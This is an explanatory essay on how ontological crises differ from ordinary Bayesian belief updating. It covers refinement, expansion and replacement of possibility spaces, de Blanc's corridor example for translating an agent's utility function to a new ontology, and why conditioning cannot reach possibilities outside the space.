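# Ontological crises and ordinary belief updating: learning within a fixed set of possibilities versus replacing the set

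## What is the difference between learning a fact and changing the set of possibilities?

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly an agent should believe things and how evidence should change the strength of those beliefs. An agent, in this literature, is anything that acts to achieve a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard Bayesian account of learning starts from a list of ways the world might be. The agent divides its confidence among these possibilities, and when evidence rules some of them out, it shifts the confidence it had in them to the rest.

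Some learning does not fit this account. Most nineteenth-century physicists had never thought of the special theory of relativity, so they gave it no probability, not even a low one. The early industrialists had no notion of a planet-wide greenhouse effect. An agent that discovers such a gap has to change its list of possibilities before it can assign probabilities to them. If it defined its goals in terms of the old list, it may no longer know what those goals refer to, which is called an ontological crisis. Philosophers call the change in the list "awareness growth", and economists study the condition before it as "unawareness". In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson say that ordinary learning constrains an agent's probabilities over a given space of possibilities, while awareness growth revises the space.

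### States, events and probabilities

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) uses "the world" for whatever object a person is concerned about and "state" for a description of that object that omits nothing relevant. If the object is an egg and the person wants to know whether it is rotten, there are two states, although a real egg has many other features. If the object is a dozen eggs, any subset may be rotten, so there are 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, states.

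The state space is the set of all states the agent distinguishes. The states are mutually exclusive, and the agent takes them to cover every case. An event is a set of states. For example, "exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten" is an event with twelve states, one for each egg that might be rotten. Philosophers more often speak of propositions, but they commonly identify a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true, so the difference is mostly in terminology.

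A probability, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is in a state or an event. The probabilities of the states add up to 1, and the probability of an event is the sum of its states' probabilities. One argument for these rules is that someone who breaks them can regard each of a set of bets as fair even though the bets together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, who therefore thinks it fair to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Together the bets cost $105 and return $100 whatever happens.

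### Learning a fact about Jan

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, uses a small example that can show both kinds of change. You sort people's politics into three states: liberal, centrist and conservative. For your friend Jan, you give these states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (Pettigrew's own figures are 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12). Now you learn for certain that Jan is not a conservative.

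The Bayesian rule for this case is conditioning. If *E* is what you have learned, and *E* had a probability above zero, your new probability for any event *A* is

P(*A* given *E*) = P(*A* and *E*) / P(*E*).

Here *E* is the event "liberal or centrist", which has probability 0.8. The new probabilities are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for "liberal" and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for "centrist". The update sets the probability of the excluded state, "conservative", to 0 and multiplies the other two probabilities by the same factor so that they again add up to 1.

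Both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of liberal to centrist stays 5 to 3. This is reasonable, because the fact you learned is true in both cases and so gives no reason to favour either. Steele and Stefánsson split the rule into two conditions that together are equivalent to it. You become certain of *E*, and your probabilities *given E* stay the same. In this example, your probability that Jan is liberal, given that Jan is not conservative, was already 0.625 before you learned anything.

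The philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to evidence that changes a probability without making anything certain. Suppose a passing remark by Jan raises your confidence that she is not a conservative from 0.8 to 0.9. If you keep the 5 to 3 ratio of liberal to centrist, your new probabilities are 0.5625 for liberal, 0.3375 for centrist and 0.1 for conservative. The three states are the same as before.

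Your beliefs about Jan may affect what you do. A utility function gives each state or outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose you want to give Jan a present, either a subscription to a liberal magazine or a novel, and you value the results as follows.

| | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Novel | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The expected utility of a choice is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its column. With the original probabilities, the magazine has an expected utility of 6.2 and the novel 7, so you buy the novel. Once you know that Jan is not a conservative, the magazine's expected utility is 7.75, so you buy the magazine instead. In this simple case of ordinary learning, the probabilities have changed but your goals, the numbers in the table, have not.

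Learning this fact differs from adding a new possibility in two ways. First, "Conservative" now has probability 0, but it is still one of your states, with a name and a column in the table. You have assigned no probability at all to a position you have never thought of. Second, you could have prepared for the fact by going through the things you might learn about Jan and deciding in advance how you would respond to each. Pettigrew points out that nobody can do this for a specific new possibility, because considering it already adds it to the set.

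### Three ways the list can change

Suppose you discover that there are two kinds of liberal: ordoliberals, who want a strong legal order around the market, and classical liberals, who want less government altogether. The state "liberal" splits in two, giving you four states instead of three. This is a refinement, because each old state either remains or becomes a set of new ones. You can keep the old probabilities, with 0.5 as the total for the two kinds of liberal, 0.3 for centrist and 0.2 for conservative.

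Your old probabilities don't settle how to divide the 0.5, and the division affects what you believe once more evidence comes in. Suppose you next learn that Jan is not an ordoliberal, a fact you could not have stated before. If you had put 0.2 of the 0.5 on ordoliberal, conditioning now leaves classical liberal and centrist at 0.375 each. If you had put 0.4 there, classical liberal falls to about 0.17 and centrist rises to 0.5. Conditioning still works in the new space, but it doesn't determine the initial division. Not everyone agrees that the old totals have to stay the same. Pettigrew thinks that someone who began with a third on each position, for lack of better information, may reasonably move to a quarter on each of the four.

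Expanding the set of possibilities is different. When you acquire the concept "leftist", meaning someone who is not a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, you see that Jan might be one. Your probabilities for the three old positions already add up to 1, so at least one of them must fall to make room for the new possibility. If you kept treating them as fair betting odds, you would pay $50, $30 and $20 for three bets, one on each old position, that each return $100. These bets looked harmless when you thought the three positions covered everything, because you would always break even. Now you would lose $100 if Jan is a leftist and still break even otherwise, with no chance of a gain.

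One way to add "leftist" is to give it a probability of 0.1 and shrink the others by a tenth, to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, which keeps them in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. But nothing in your earlier beliefs determines the 0.1, and taking it from the others in proportion is also an assumption. If half the people you used to call liberals now seem to you to be leftists, you will want to take more from "liberal".

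Refinement restores neglected distinctions between states, and expansion restores ignored states. Savage separates these two omissions in his remarks on small and large worlds, where he says that a smaller world arises from a larger one when we neglect some distinctions between states, not when we ignore some states outright. "The brown egg is rotten" fully describes a world that consists of one brown egg. In the world of the whole dozen, it leaves eleven eggs undescribed, and so corresponds to 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, states. The economists Karni and Vierø make the same distinction in their model. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes it, refinement gives a richer set of events on the same space, and expansion enlarges the space.

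Whether an agent has refined or expanded her set of possibilities can depend on what she had tacitly assumed. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She considers two states, "the moth eats the cactus" and "it does not". Then she sees a moth land on a native plant, and it occurs to her that the moth might itself become a pest. If her old states left that question open, she has refined them. If she had assumed that the moth would do no other harm, her old states covered only the harmless cases, and she has expanded the set. Refinement and expansion also sometimes occur together.

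Now suppose you replace the set of possibilities by giving up the left-right scale. You come to think that people have no position on it, and that your labels reflected tone of voice and choice of newspaper as much as opinion. You now describe Jan by her answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether taxes should rise, whether immigration should rise, and whether cannabis should be legal. This gives eight possible states. "Liberal" is neither one of these states nor a set of them, because two people with the same three answers may have had different labels under your old scheme. Your old probability of 0.5 therefore no longer applies to any state or set of states.

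This is easy to confuse with a refinement, since both make the description of Jan more detailed. In another of Pettigrew's cases, which is a refinement, you begin with "left" and "right" and then add a social axis, libertarian against authoritarian. Each of the four resulting positions is still on the left or on the right, so the old probabilities remain as the totals for each side.

When you replace one set of possibilities with another, you can still use your old probabilities if you estimate how the two sets are related. For example, you might guess that 70 per cent of the people you would have called liberals want more immigration, along with 50 per cent of the centrists and 20 per cent of the conservatives. The probability that Jan wants more immigration is then (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.54. But the three percentages are new judgements that the old set could not have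 contained, and the sum makes sense only if you treat the labels as real facts about people in addition to their opinions. If you no longer believe in the labels, it is better to set new probabilities from what you remember Jan saying.

The term "replacement" has a broad and a narrow sense. Steele and Stefánsson say that all awareness growth replaces the old possibility space with an entirely new one, because even splitting one possibility changes what the remaining ones are. In their formal model, though, the agent keeps all its basic propositions and adds more, so there is no replacement in the narrow sense, where old terms drop out. Their book mentions a case close to narrow replacement, in which a believer in homeopathy discovers that it has no physical effect and strikes it off the list of physical treatments, but they leave such cases for later work. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) draws a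 similar contrast in scientific inquiry, between a local repair, which keeps the concepts fixed, and a change of representation.

### Which state, and which model

So far the agent has had one description of its world at a time, but often it has several. A model, or ontology, is a state space together with rules for how the state changes and what the agent will observe in each state. Each model the agent considers is a hypothesis, and the set of models among which it divides its probability is its hypothesis space. The agent can then be uncertain both about which model is correct and about which state the world is in according to a given model. De Blanc (2011) distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, and adds that one might prefer to do without the distinction.

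Suppose you give probability 0.9 to a model of politics with the three familiar positions and 0.1 to a model with four, in which "leftist" has probability 0.2 and the others 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The probability that Jan is a leftist is then 0.02. You learn that she is neither a liberal nor a conservative, which had probability 0.3 under the three-position model and 0.44 under the four-position model. Conditioning on this raises the probability of the four-position model from 0.10 to 0.14 and the probability that Jan is a leftist from 0.02 to about 0.064. A single update has changed your confidence in both the model and Jan's position.

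A fixed hypothesis space can therefore contain more than one ontology. An agent that starts with both a three-position and a four-position model of politics in mind can move from the first to the second by ordinary updating, which changes its ontology but not its hypothesis space. For the purposes of belief, you could treat each pairing of a model with one of its states as a single possibility, seven in all, and the distinction between models and states would disappear. A five-position model is outside all seven pairings, so the agent would have to change its hypothesis space to adopt it.

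The layers matter again when goals come in. Your table of presents has three columns. If the four-position model wins, you can update your beliefs without difficulty, but the table has no value for giving a liberal magazine to a leftist. Conversely, if you only want Jan to come to dinner on Friday, you can discard the whole left-right scale and still know exactly what you want, even though your beliefs about her politics have to start almost from nothing. Steele and Stefánsson take the agent's goals as given and ask about its beliefs, while de Blanc starts from the goals. When an agent's set of possibilities changes, we therefore need to ask both what it should now believe and what, if anything, its old goals imply it should want.

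## What is an ontological crisis, and what did the first worked example show?

An agent in an ontological crisis has adopted a new model of its world while its goals are still stated in terms of the old one. It may predict the results of its actions better than before but still be unable to choose an action, because it has no utilities for the new states.

The name goes back to de Blanc's 2011 paper, written at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Wei Dai credits him with the phrase in the LessWrong post *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. De Blanc was thinking of artificial agents whose goals a programmer writes by hand. The programmer assigns a utility to each state of the ontology, which is possible only if the programmer understands the ontology. An ontology that the agent has learned from experience may be too strange for that, but an agent that could never leave its first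 ontology would not be very powerful. So de Blanc considers an agent that begins with an ontology its programmer understands, O₀, and a utility function over the states of O₀, and then comes to believe that another ontology, O₁, models its environment more accurately.

Suppose an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can work out from their movements how well it is doing. Then it switches to quantum physics. Atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental in the new ontology, so the agent's new description of the world may not mention them. The agent can describe the region in more detail than before, but it can no longer compute the quantity it cared about. The table of presents for Jan lacked only a column for "leftist", whereas here every column is missing. An agent whose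 goal concerned only its own sensor readings would avoid the problem, but de Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and a reading is only a proxy for it.

Other writers use the term more loosely. The revision history of the AI Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* entry shows that contributors were working on it by September 2012. The current version on LessWrong says an ontological crisis happens when any agent, human or not, has its model of reality change, and its main human example is a believer's loss of faith in God. Wei Dai doubts that this example is a crisis, or at least a severe one. He argues that a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world with no gods, and that both are very different from a world of microscopic particles.

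### A corridor with one cell too few

De Blanc works out a solution for a simple kind of ontology, the finite state model, which has a finite number of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Both the new state and the reading can also depend on chance. The agent's body determines which actions it can take and which readings it can get, and de Blanc assumes that these possible actions and readings never change.

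A model of this kind is a small set of number tables. Each action has a transition matrix, with a column for each state the agent might start from and a row for each state it might end up in. Each entry is the probability that the action takes the agent from the column's state to the row's state. Another table, the output matrix, has a column for each state and a row for each possible reading.

In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, cell 4, so that cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0.

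| | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix for moving left is the mirror image. The output matrix, A₀, has one row for each of the three readings. Its columns for cells 2 and 3 are identical because the agent sees "neither end" in both.

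The agent now discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc takes this for granted and asks only what the agent should do next. The new model, O₁, works the same way, with 5 × 5 transition matrices and an output matrix, A₁, in which cells 2, 3 and 4 all give the reading "neither end". This is a replacement in the narrow sense, at least for the inner cells, because old cells 2 and 3 don't correspond exactly to any cell or group of cells in the new corridor.

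De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. He allows that it might, less naturally, stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. He finds any other answer counterintuitive, so the example can test whether a general method gives a sensible result.

### The translation map

The method matches each new state to an old state and gives it the old state's utility. This requires a function from O₁ to O₀, which de Blanc calls φ. The function has to go from new states to old ones because the utilities are defined on the old states. The LessWrong entry describes the mapping in the opposite direction, from old ontologies into new ones.

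A new state may not have one clear counterpart, so φ can spread it over several old states, with weights that add up to 1. The utility of the new state is then the average of the old utilities, using these weights:

U₁(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state, given new state) × U₀(old state).

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in their labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing so. He expects this last condition to be the useful one, reasoning that two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore each other.

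To measure how close φ comes, he adds a second function from old states to new, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With both functions, you can use either model to simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict the result of moving right in the new corridor, for example, you can translate your new cell into old cells with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new transition matrix gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

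For "close" de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the approximate ones are q₁, q₂ and so on, the divergence is the sum of the terms pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the distributions are the same, and it becomes large when the approximation gives little probability to something likely. Applied to two matrices, D(P ‖ Q) is the total of the divergences between their columns. The functions φ and φ⁻¹ should make the following quantity as small as possible, where T₀ and T₁ are the transition matrices and each sum runs over the actions:

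sum of D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + sum of D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in the paper differs slightly from the version above. Its two sensor terms contain the products φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹, which are undefined for the corridor. For example, φ⁻¹ has four columns, one for each old cell, but A₀φ has three rows, one for each reading, so you can't multiply them. The version above follows the text, where de Blanc says that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. It also makes more sense, because a reading is the same in both models and needs no translation back.

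De Blanc searched for the best pair of functions by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes as long as they improve the result. The runs stopped at several different local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The best of ten runs gave this φ.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
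| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor maps to the matching end of the old one, and the cell next to each end maps to the cell next to the matching end. The middle cell, which has no counterpart, splits almost equally between the two old inner cells. Only new cell 5 maps to old cell 4, so the translated goal gives new cell 5 a utility of 1 and the others 0. The agent should therefore stand at the right end, as de Blanc thought.

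The function from old cells to new ones is less sharp. It sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with weight 0.715, to new cell 3 with 0.270 and to new cell 1 with 0.014. Some spreading is unavoidable. If each of the four old cells went to just one of the five new cells, at least one new cell would have zero probability in every prediction. Since some move certainly leads to that cell, the divergence would be infinite.

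Even with this translation, the old model predicts movement from the inner cells of the new corridor poorly. In the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle cell certainly reaches cell 4. Going through the old model, φ puts the agent about half in old cell 2 and half in old cell 3, the move takes these to old cells 3 and 4, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back to the new corridor. The resulting prediction gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 on cell 5 and 0.14 on cell 3. De Blanc remarks that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is roughly true starting from the old corridor, where each inner cell returns to itself with a weight of about 0.85. But the new middle cell returns to itself with a weight of only 0.276, less than the weight on either neighbouring cell.

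### A goal that he did not try

De Blanc tested one goal, which was easy to translate because the agent's sensors identify the right-hand end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the old utilities would have been 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the translated utilities for the five new cells would have been the third row of φ, which is 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0. The agent would then go to new cell 4 if it could.

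It isn't obvious which cell in the longer corridor corresponds to old cell 3, which was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right end. Those are now different places, new cell 3 and new cell 4. The agent should go to new cell 4 if the programmer chose the old cell because it was next to an exit at the right end, but to new cell 3 if she chose it because it was two steps from a charging point at the left end. The old utility function would be the same in either case, so no method that uses only that function and the two models can determine which she meant.

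The value of 0.496 for the middle cell is also strange. The old goal was all or nothing, but the new one makes the middle cell about half as good as cell 4. An agent in the middle cell would now stay there rather than take a 40 per cent chance of reaching cell 4 and a 60 per cent chance of ending up somewhere worthless. Nothing in the old goal supports this trade-off. The 0.496 is also not the probability of anything the agent could find out, because the agent already knows that it is in new cell 3, and there is no further fact about which old cell that "really" is. The weight measures how well two models fit together, but the method uses it as a measure of how much the agent wants something.

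### Limits and objections

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and would take too much computation for large ones, and hopes others will find new solutions. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, when states are continuous, and when ontologies are large and structured. So the method can't yet handle his own example of temperature, because the positions and speeds of atoms are continuous and a region of space contains a vast number of atoms.

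A larger version of the same algorithm might not be enough either, because the method relies on the two models being nearly isomorphic. A corridor of five cells is very like a corridor of four. Classical and quantum physics give similar predictions about the temperature of a room, but their states may not match up one by one. De Blanc gives no reason for choosing the Kullback-Leibler divergence over other measures, and a different measure could favour a different map.

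Colthurst (2013), in a post later copied to LessWrong, makes two objections. The smaller one is that the agent shouldn't need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new ontology will usually also suggest how it relates to the old one. For example, special relativity limited velocities to the speed of light and also gave physicists a rule for combining velocities under that limit. The objection is partly true of the corridor. An agent that finds the fifth cell by counting its steps from one end to the other also learns that the ends are still the ends. But it can't tell from the count whether "cell 3" meant the third from the left or the one next to the right end.

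Colthurst's larger objection is that the translated utility function may have the wrong shape. Suppose an agent believes a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to be as far along it as possible, so each position's utility is its number. It then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones, making 100 positions numbered 0 to 99. If φ maps each new position to the old one that contains it, new positions 0 to 9 all have a utility of 0, positions 10 to 19 all have a utility of 1, and so on. An agent at position 12 therefore has no reason to move to 13. Colthurst thinks the agent would really want utility to rise smoothly along the line.

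A reader replied to Colthurst that φ can spread a new state over several old ones, so the utilities need not jump. This is partly true in the corridor. If the agent wants to be as far right as possible, and the old cells have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the φ in the table gives the new cells 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. Utility rises with every step to the right, so there is no staircase, but the first and last steps add twice as much as the two in the middle. An even slope would be 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4. Colthurst suggests that the designer also give the agent preferences about utility functions themselves, such as favoring smooth or simple ones, and let these settle what the old goal leaves open. He accepts that this moves the problem to choosing those preferences.

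Readers of Wei Dai's post raised the same difficulty more generally. He describes a robot that collects loose change around a house and whose model of the world consists of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with particle physics, and the robot's software crashes because its utility function no longer receives the inputs it needs. One commenter pointed out that many different translations would keep the robot collecting change in its old surroundings, so this requirement alone leaves a great deal undecided. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) makes a similar complaint, that people who write about these crises usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve them. In the corridor example, the right end has a fairly obvious resolution of this kind, but old cell 3 does not.

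De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai is not sure they have a method for this. He thinks they mostly keep their everyday ontology and goals, and use new physics only for particular predictions. They can therefore accept that the world consists of particles without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain.

De Blanc expects that, in practice, an agent would have a probability distribution over many ontologies, which the programmer might describe compactly as a family. The programmer would write utilities for one ontology and have a program translate them to all the others before turning the agent on. In the corridor case, the family might be corridors of every length up to some limit. The agent would then always have a utility function when it changed its mind about the length.

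His alternative would remove the distinction between models and states by using a single model with utilities for only some of its states. For the two corridors, this model would have nine states, four in the short corridor and five in the long one. The programmer would give utilities to the first four, and the agent would have to generalise from these to the other five. The problem then looks less like a crisis and more like filling in missing utilities, although the question of what they should be is the same. The approach also requires the model to include the long corridor's five states from the start.

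## Why can conditioning not reach a possibility outside the space?

If de Blanc's agent considered only a four-cell corridor, it could not have discovered the fifth cell by conditioning, because conditioning only moves probability among the possibilities an agent already has. This follows from the definition alone, P(*A* given *E*) = P(*A* and *E*) / P(*E*).

### What the rule does to each state

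Every state in *E* is also in the whole state space Ω, so "Ω and *E*" is the same event as *E*, and P(Ω given *E*) = P(*E*) / P(*E*) = 1. The old states have a total probability of 1 both before and after the update. Whatever the agent learns, no probability is left for a possibility it omitted.

As in Jan's case, an update on *E* sets the probability of every state that *E* rules out to 0 and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/P(*E*). It never adds a state. A series of updates can't add one either, because conditioning on one event and then another gives the same result as conditioning once on their intersection, which is also an event in the old space.

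Conditioning also can't raise the probability of a possibility that is in the space but has probability 0. The event "*A* and *E*" is a part of *A*, so it can't be more probable than *A*. If P(*A*) is 0, the numerator in the formula for P(*A* | *E*) is therefore 0 for every *E* the agent might learn. Romanovskiy's (2022) master's thesis, *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, gives a proof of the same kind and applies it to Einstein's theory of general relativity. If physicists had been required to give the theory a probability of 0 when it appeared, no observation could have raised that probability.

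If *E* itself had probability 0, the rule requires dividing 0 by 0 and so gives no answer. Steele and Stefánsson leave open how an agent should revise its beliefs after learning something it had given probability 0.

In a continuous space, an outcome with probability 0 can still happen, and it can be possible to condition on it. Suppose a pointer can stop at any angle on a dial, with no angle favoured. The probability that it stops at exactly 90 degrees is 0, because there are infinitely many equally likely angles, yet it will stop at some exact angle. Mathematicians handle this with densities, which here means probability per degree. They can condition on a narrow band around 90 degrees and see what the result approaches as the band shrinks. The result sometimes depends on how they choose the bands, but 90 degrees is already in the space. If an agent has only thought of four cells, a fifth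 cell is not in its space and has no density.

Jeffrey's extension of the rule has the same limits. It divides the space into events B₁, B₂ and so on, takes their new probabilities from experience, and sets

new P(*A*) = sum over *i* of P(*A* given Bᵢ) × new P(Bᵢ).

When *A* is the whole space, each P(*A* given Bᵢ) is 1, so the sum in Jeffrey's rule is 1. When the old P(*A*) was 0, each of these conditional probabilities is 0, so the new probability is 0 too. Jeffrey's example is a person who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and revises her probabilities for its being green, blue or violet, without becoming certain of anything. Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that the three colours already have a place in her thinking. The rule updates her other beliefs to reflect her new confidence in each colour, but it doesn't explain how she came to have the idea of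 violet.

### A corridor that seems slippery

In the corridor example, the agent keeps conditioning with only the four-cell model, in which every step succeeds. It starts at the left end, moves right three times, and expects the readings "middle", "middle", "right end", where "middle" means that it sees neither end. The real corridor has five cells, so the third reading is also "middle". The agent gave that sequence a probability of 0, so conditioning on it is undefined and gives the agent no new beliefs.

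Most agents allow for some error, so suppose this one thinks that each attempted step fails independently with an unknown probability *s*, leaving it where it was. It starts by treating every value of *s* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In fact, its steps never fail. The following calculation extends de Blanc's example and is not in his paper.

In each run the agent starts at the left end, attempts four steps to the right and notes the reading after each. Because the real corridor has five cells, every run reads middle, middle, middle, right end. In the four-cell model, this can happen in only two ways. The first attempt must succeed, or the agent would still see the left end. The fourth must also succeed, because that is when the agent reaches the right end. Of the second and third attempts, one must succeed and the other fail. Each way has probability *s*(1 − *s*)³, so the probability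 of the sequence is

2*s*(1 − *s*)³.

This expression reaches its maximum at *s* = 1/4, where its slope, 2(1 − *s*)²(1 − 4*s*), is zero. After *n* runs, the agent's probability density for *s* is proportional to *s*ⁿ(1 − *s*)³ⁿ, and the mean of *s* under this density is (*n* + 1) / (4*n* + 2).

| Runs so far | Average estimate of *s* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
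| 10 | 0.262 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.007 |

The agent becomes more and more certain that about one step in four fails. It applies the rule correctly, but its model can explain a late arrival only by a failed step.

At *s* = 1/4, the agent assigns a probability of 27/128, or about 21 per cent, to the sequence that happens every time. Its full predictions for the next run are as follows.

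| Readings | Predicted probability | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, middle, right end, right end | 42% | Never |
| Left end after the first attempt | 25% | Never |
| Middle, middle, middle, right end | 21% | Always |
| Middle all four times | 12% | Never |

These predictions don't improve. After a million identical runs, the agent still gives a probability of about one in five to the sequence it has always seen, and twice that to one it has never seen. The probability it gives to everything it has seen shrinks by a factor of nearly five with each run, but conditioning divides by that probability, so the shrinkage doesn't affect its new beliefs.

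When *s* is 1/4, each step succeeds three times out of four, so three steps take four attempts on average, which is the number the real corridor requires. But *s* doesn't measure a real failure rate, because a real failure rate would not depend on when the agent stopped looking. If every run had stopped after three attempts, the readings would always have been middle, middle, middle, and the best value of *s* would have been about 0.42. An agent that mistook *s* for a real failure rate might pay for wheel repairs it doesn't need.

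### Settling on the least bad hypothesis

Statisticians call a hypothesis space misspecified if it does not contain the process that produces the data. The four-cell model with every possible value of *s* is misspecified. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps conditioning in such a space ends up with its probability confined to a set that depends on the model, the hypotheses to which the prior gives weight, and the real distribution of the observations. When the model is correct, this set contains only the true value, and the agent's probability converges on it.

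Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe the set more precisely as the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The probability gathers near these hypotheses. De Blanc used the same divergence to choose his translation map. In the corridor, the truth gives the one observed sequence a probability of 1, so the divergence of each hypothesis is log(1 / (2*s*(1 − *s*)³)). It is smallest at *s* = 1/4, where it is about 1.56 in natural logarithms. If the true process were in the space, the minimum would be 0. The agent gets as close to the truth as its space allows, but it cannot tell from conditioning how far away that is.

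The corridor agent settles down, but Berk showed that an agent may not. When several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the probability need not converge on any fixed division among them. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a quarter of the time and that it lands heads three quarters of the time. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "three quarters" by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If the agent starts with even odds, they are 59,049 to 1 when heads are ten ahead. In an endless series of fair tosses, heads and tails will each take a lead of ten, or of any other size, again and again. The agent therefore keeps switching between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the probability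 does converge on a single point even though the model may be wrong.

When every candidate is false, it is also less clear that conditioning is the best way to divide confidence among them. Working in Berk's framework, Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way an agent learning alone may benefit from departing from Bayes's rule. Adding a true candidate to the list would take a different kind of change.

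### Zero and no probability at all

More evidence of the same kind doesn't help the corridor agent. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, worked out what richer evidence could achieve, such as an experience that the agent can't put into words. They asked when you can add propositions, including ones the agent could not express, so that a change from one set of probabilities to another over the same states becomes ordinary conditioning on one of those propositions. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates their answer that this is possible exactly when there is some number *B* such that no state's new probability is more than *B* times its old one. If there are finitely many states, this means only that no state may go from 0 to a positive probability.

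Suppose that after a dinner with Jan your probabilities for liberal, centrist and conservative go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and you can't say why. Let *D* be a complete description of the dinner, and suppose *D* had a probability of 2/15 if Jan is a liberal, 2/9 if she is a centrist and 1 if she is a conservative. Then the total probability of *D* was 1/3, and conditioning on it produces your new numbers. You could do the same for almost any other change. But no description can raise a state's probability from 0, because the new probability is at most the old one divided by P(*D*).

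Huttegger concludes that a change that can't be represented in this way doesn't come from learning and is irrational, at least to a first approximation. This doesn't apply to someone who has just thought of leftists, because the theorem compares two distributions over the same states and she has changed the states. Describing her as having moved from 0 to 0.1 would make her look irrational, but she never gave "leftist" a probability of 0.

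Conditioning also treats a possibility with probability 0 differently from one the agent has never thought of. If P(*A*) is 0, the rule returns 0. If the agent has never thought of *A*, then P(*A*) and P(*A* and *E*) are undefined, so the rule cannot be applied.

Romanovskiy describes two ways to picture a Bayesian agent. In one, the agent has a probability for every possible proposition, including scientific theories that nobody has invented, so its awareness can't grow. In the other, it has probabilities for a limited number of propositions and can come across more. When it does, as with "leftist", the total probability of the old possibilities has to fall below 1 to make room for the new one. Conditioning can't lower that total, because an event with probability 1 still has probability 1 after every update.

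Steele and Stefánsson point out that even which claims are certain depends on what the agent is aware of. If an agent has thought only of liberals, centrists and conservatives, "Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative" is true in every state the agent considers. Once the agent thinks of leftists, the claim might be false. The whole space still has probability 1, but it now includes states in which Jan is a leftist.

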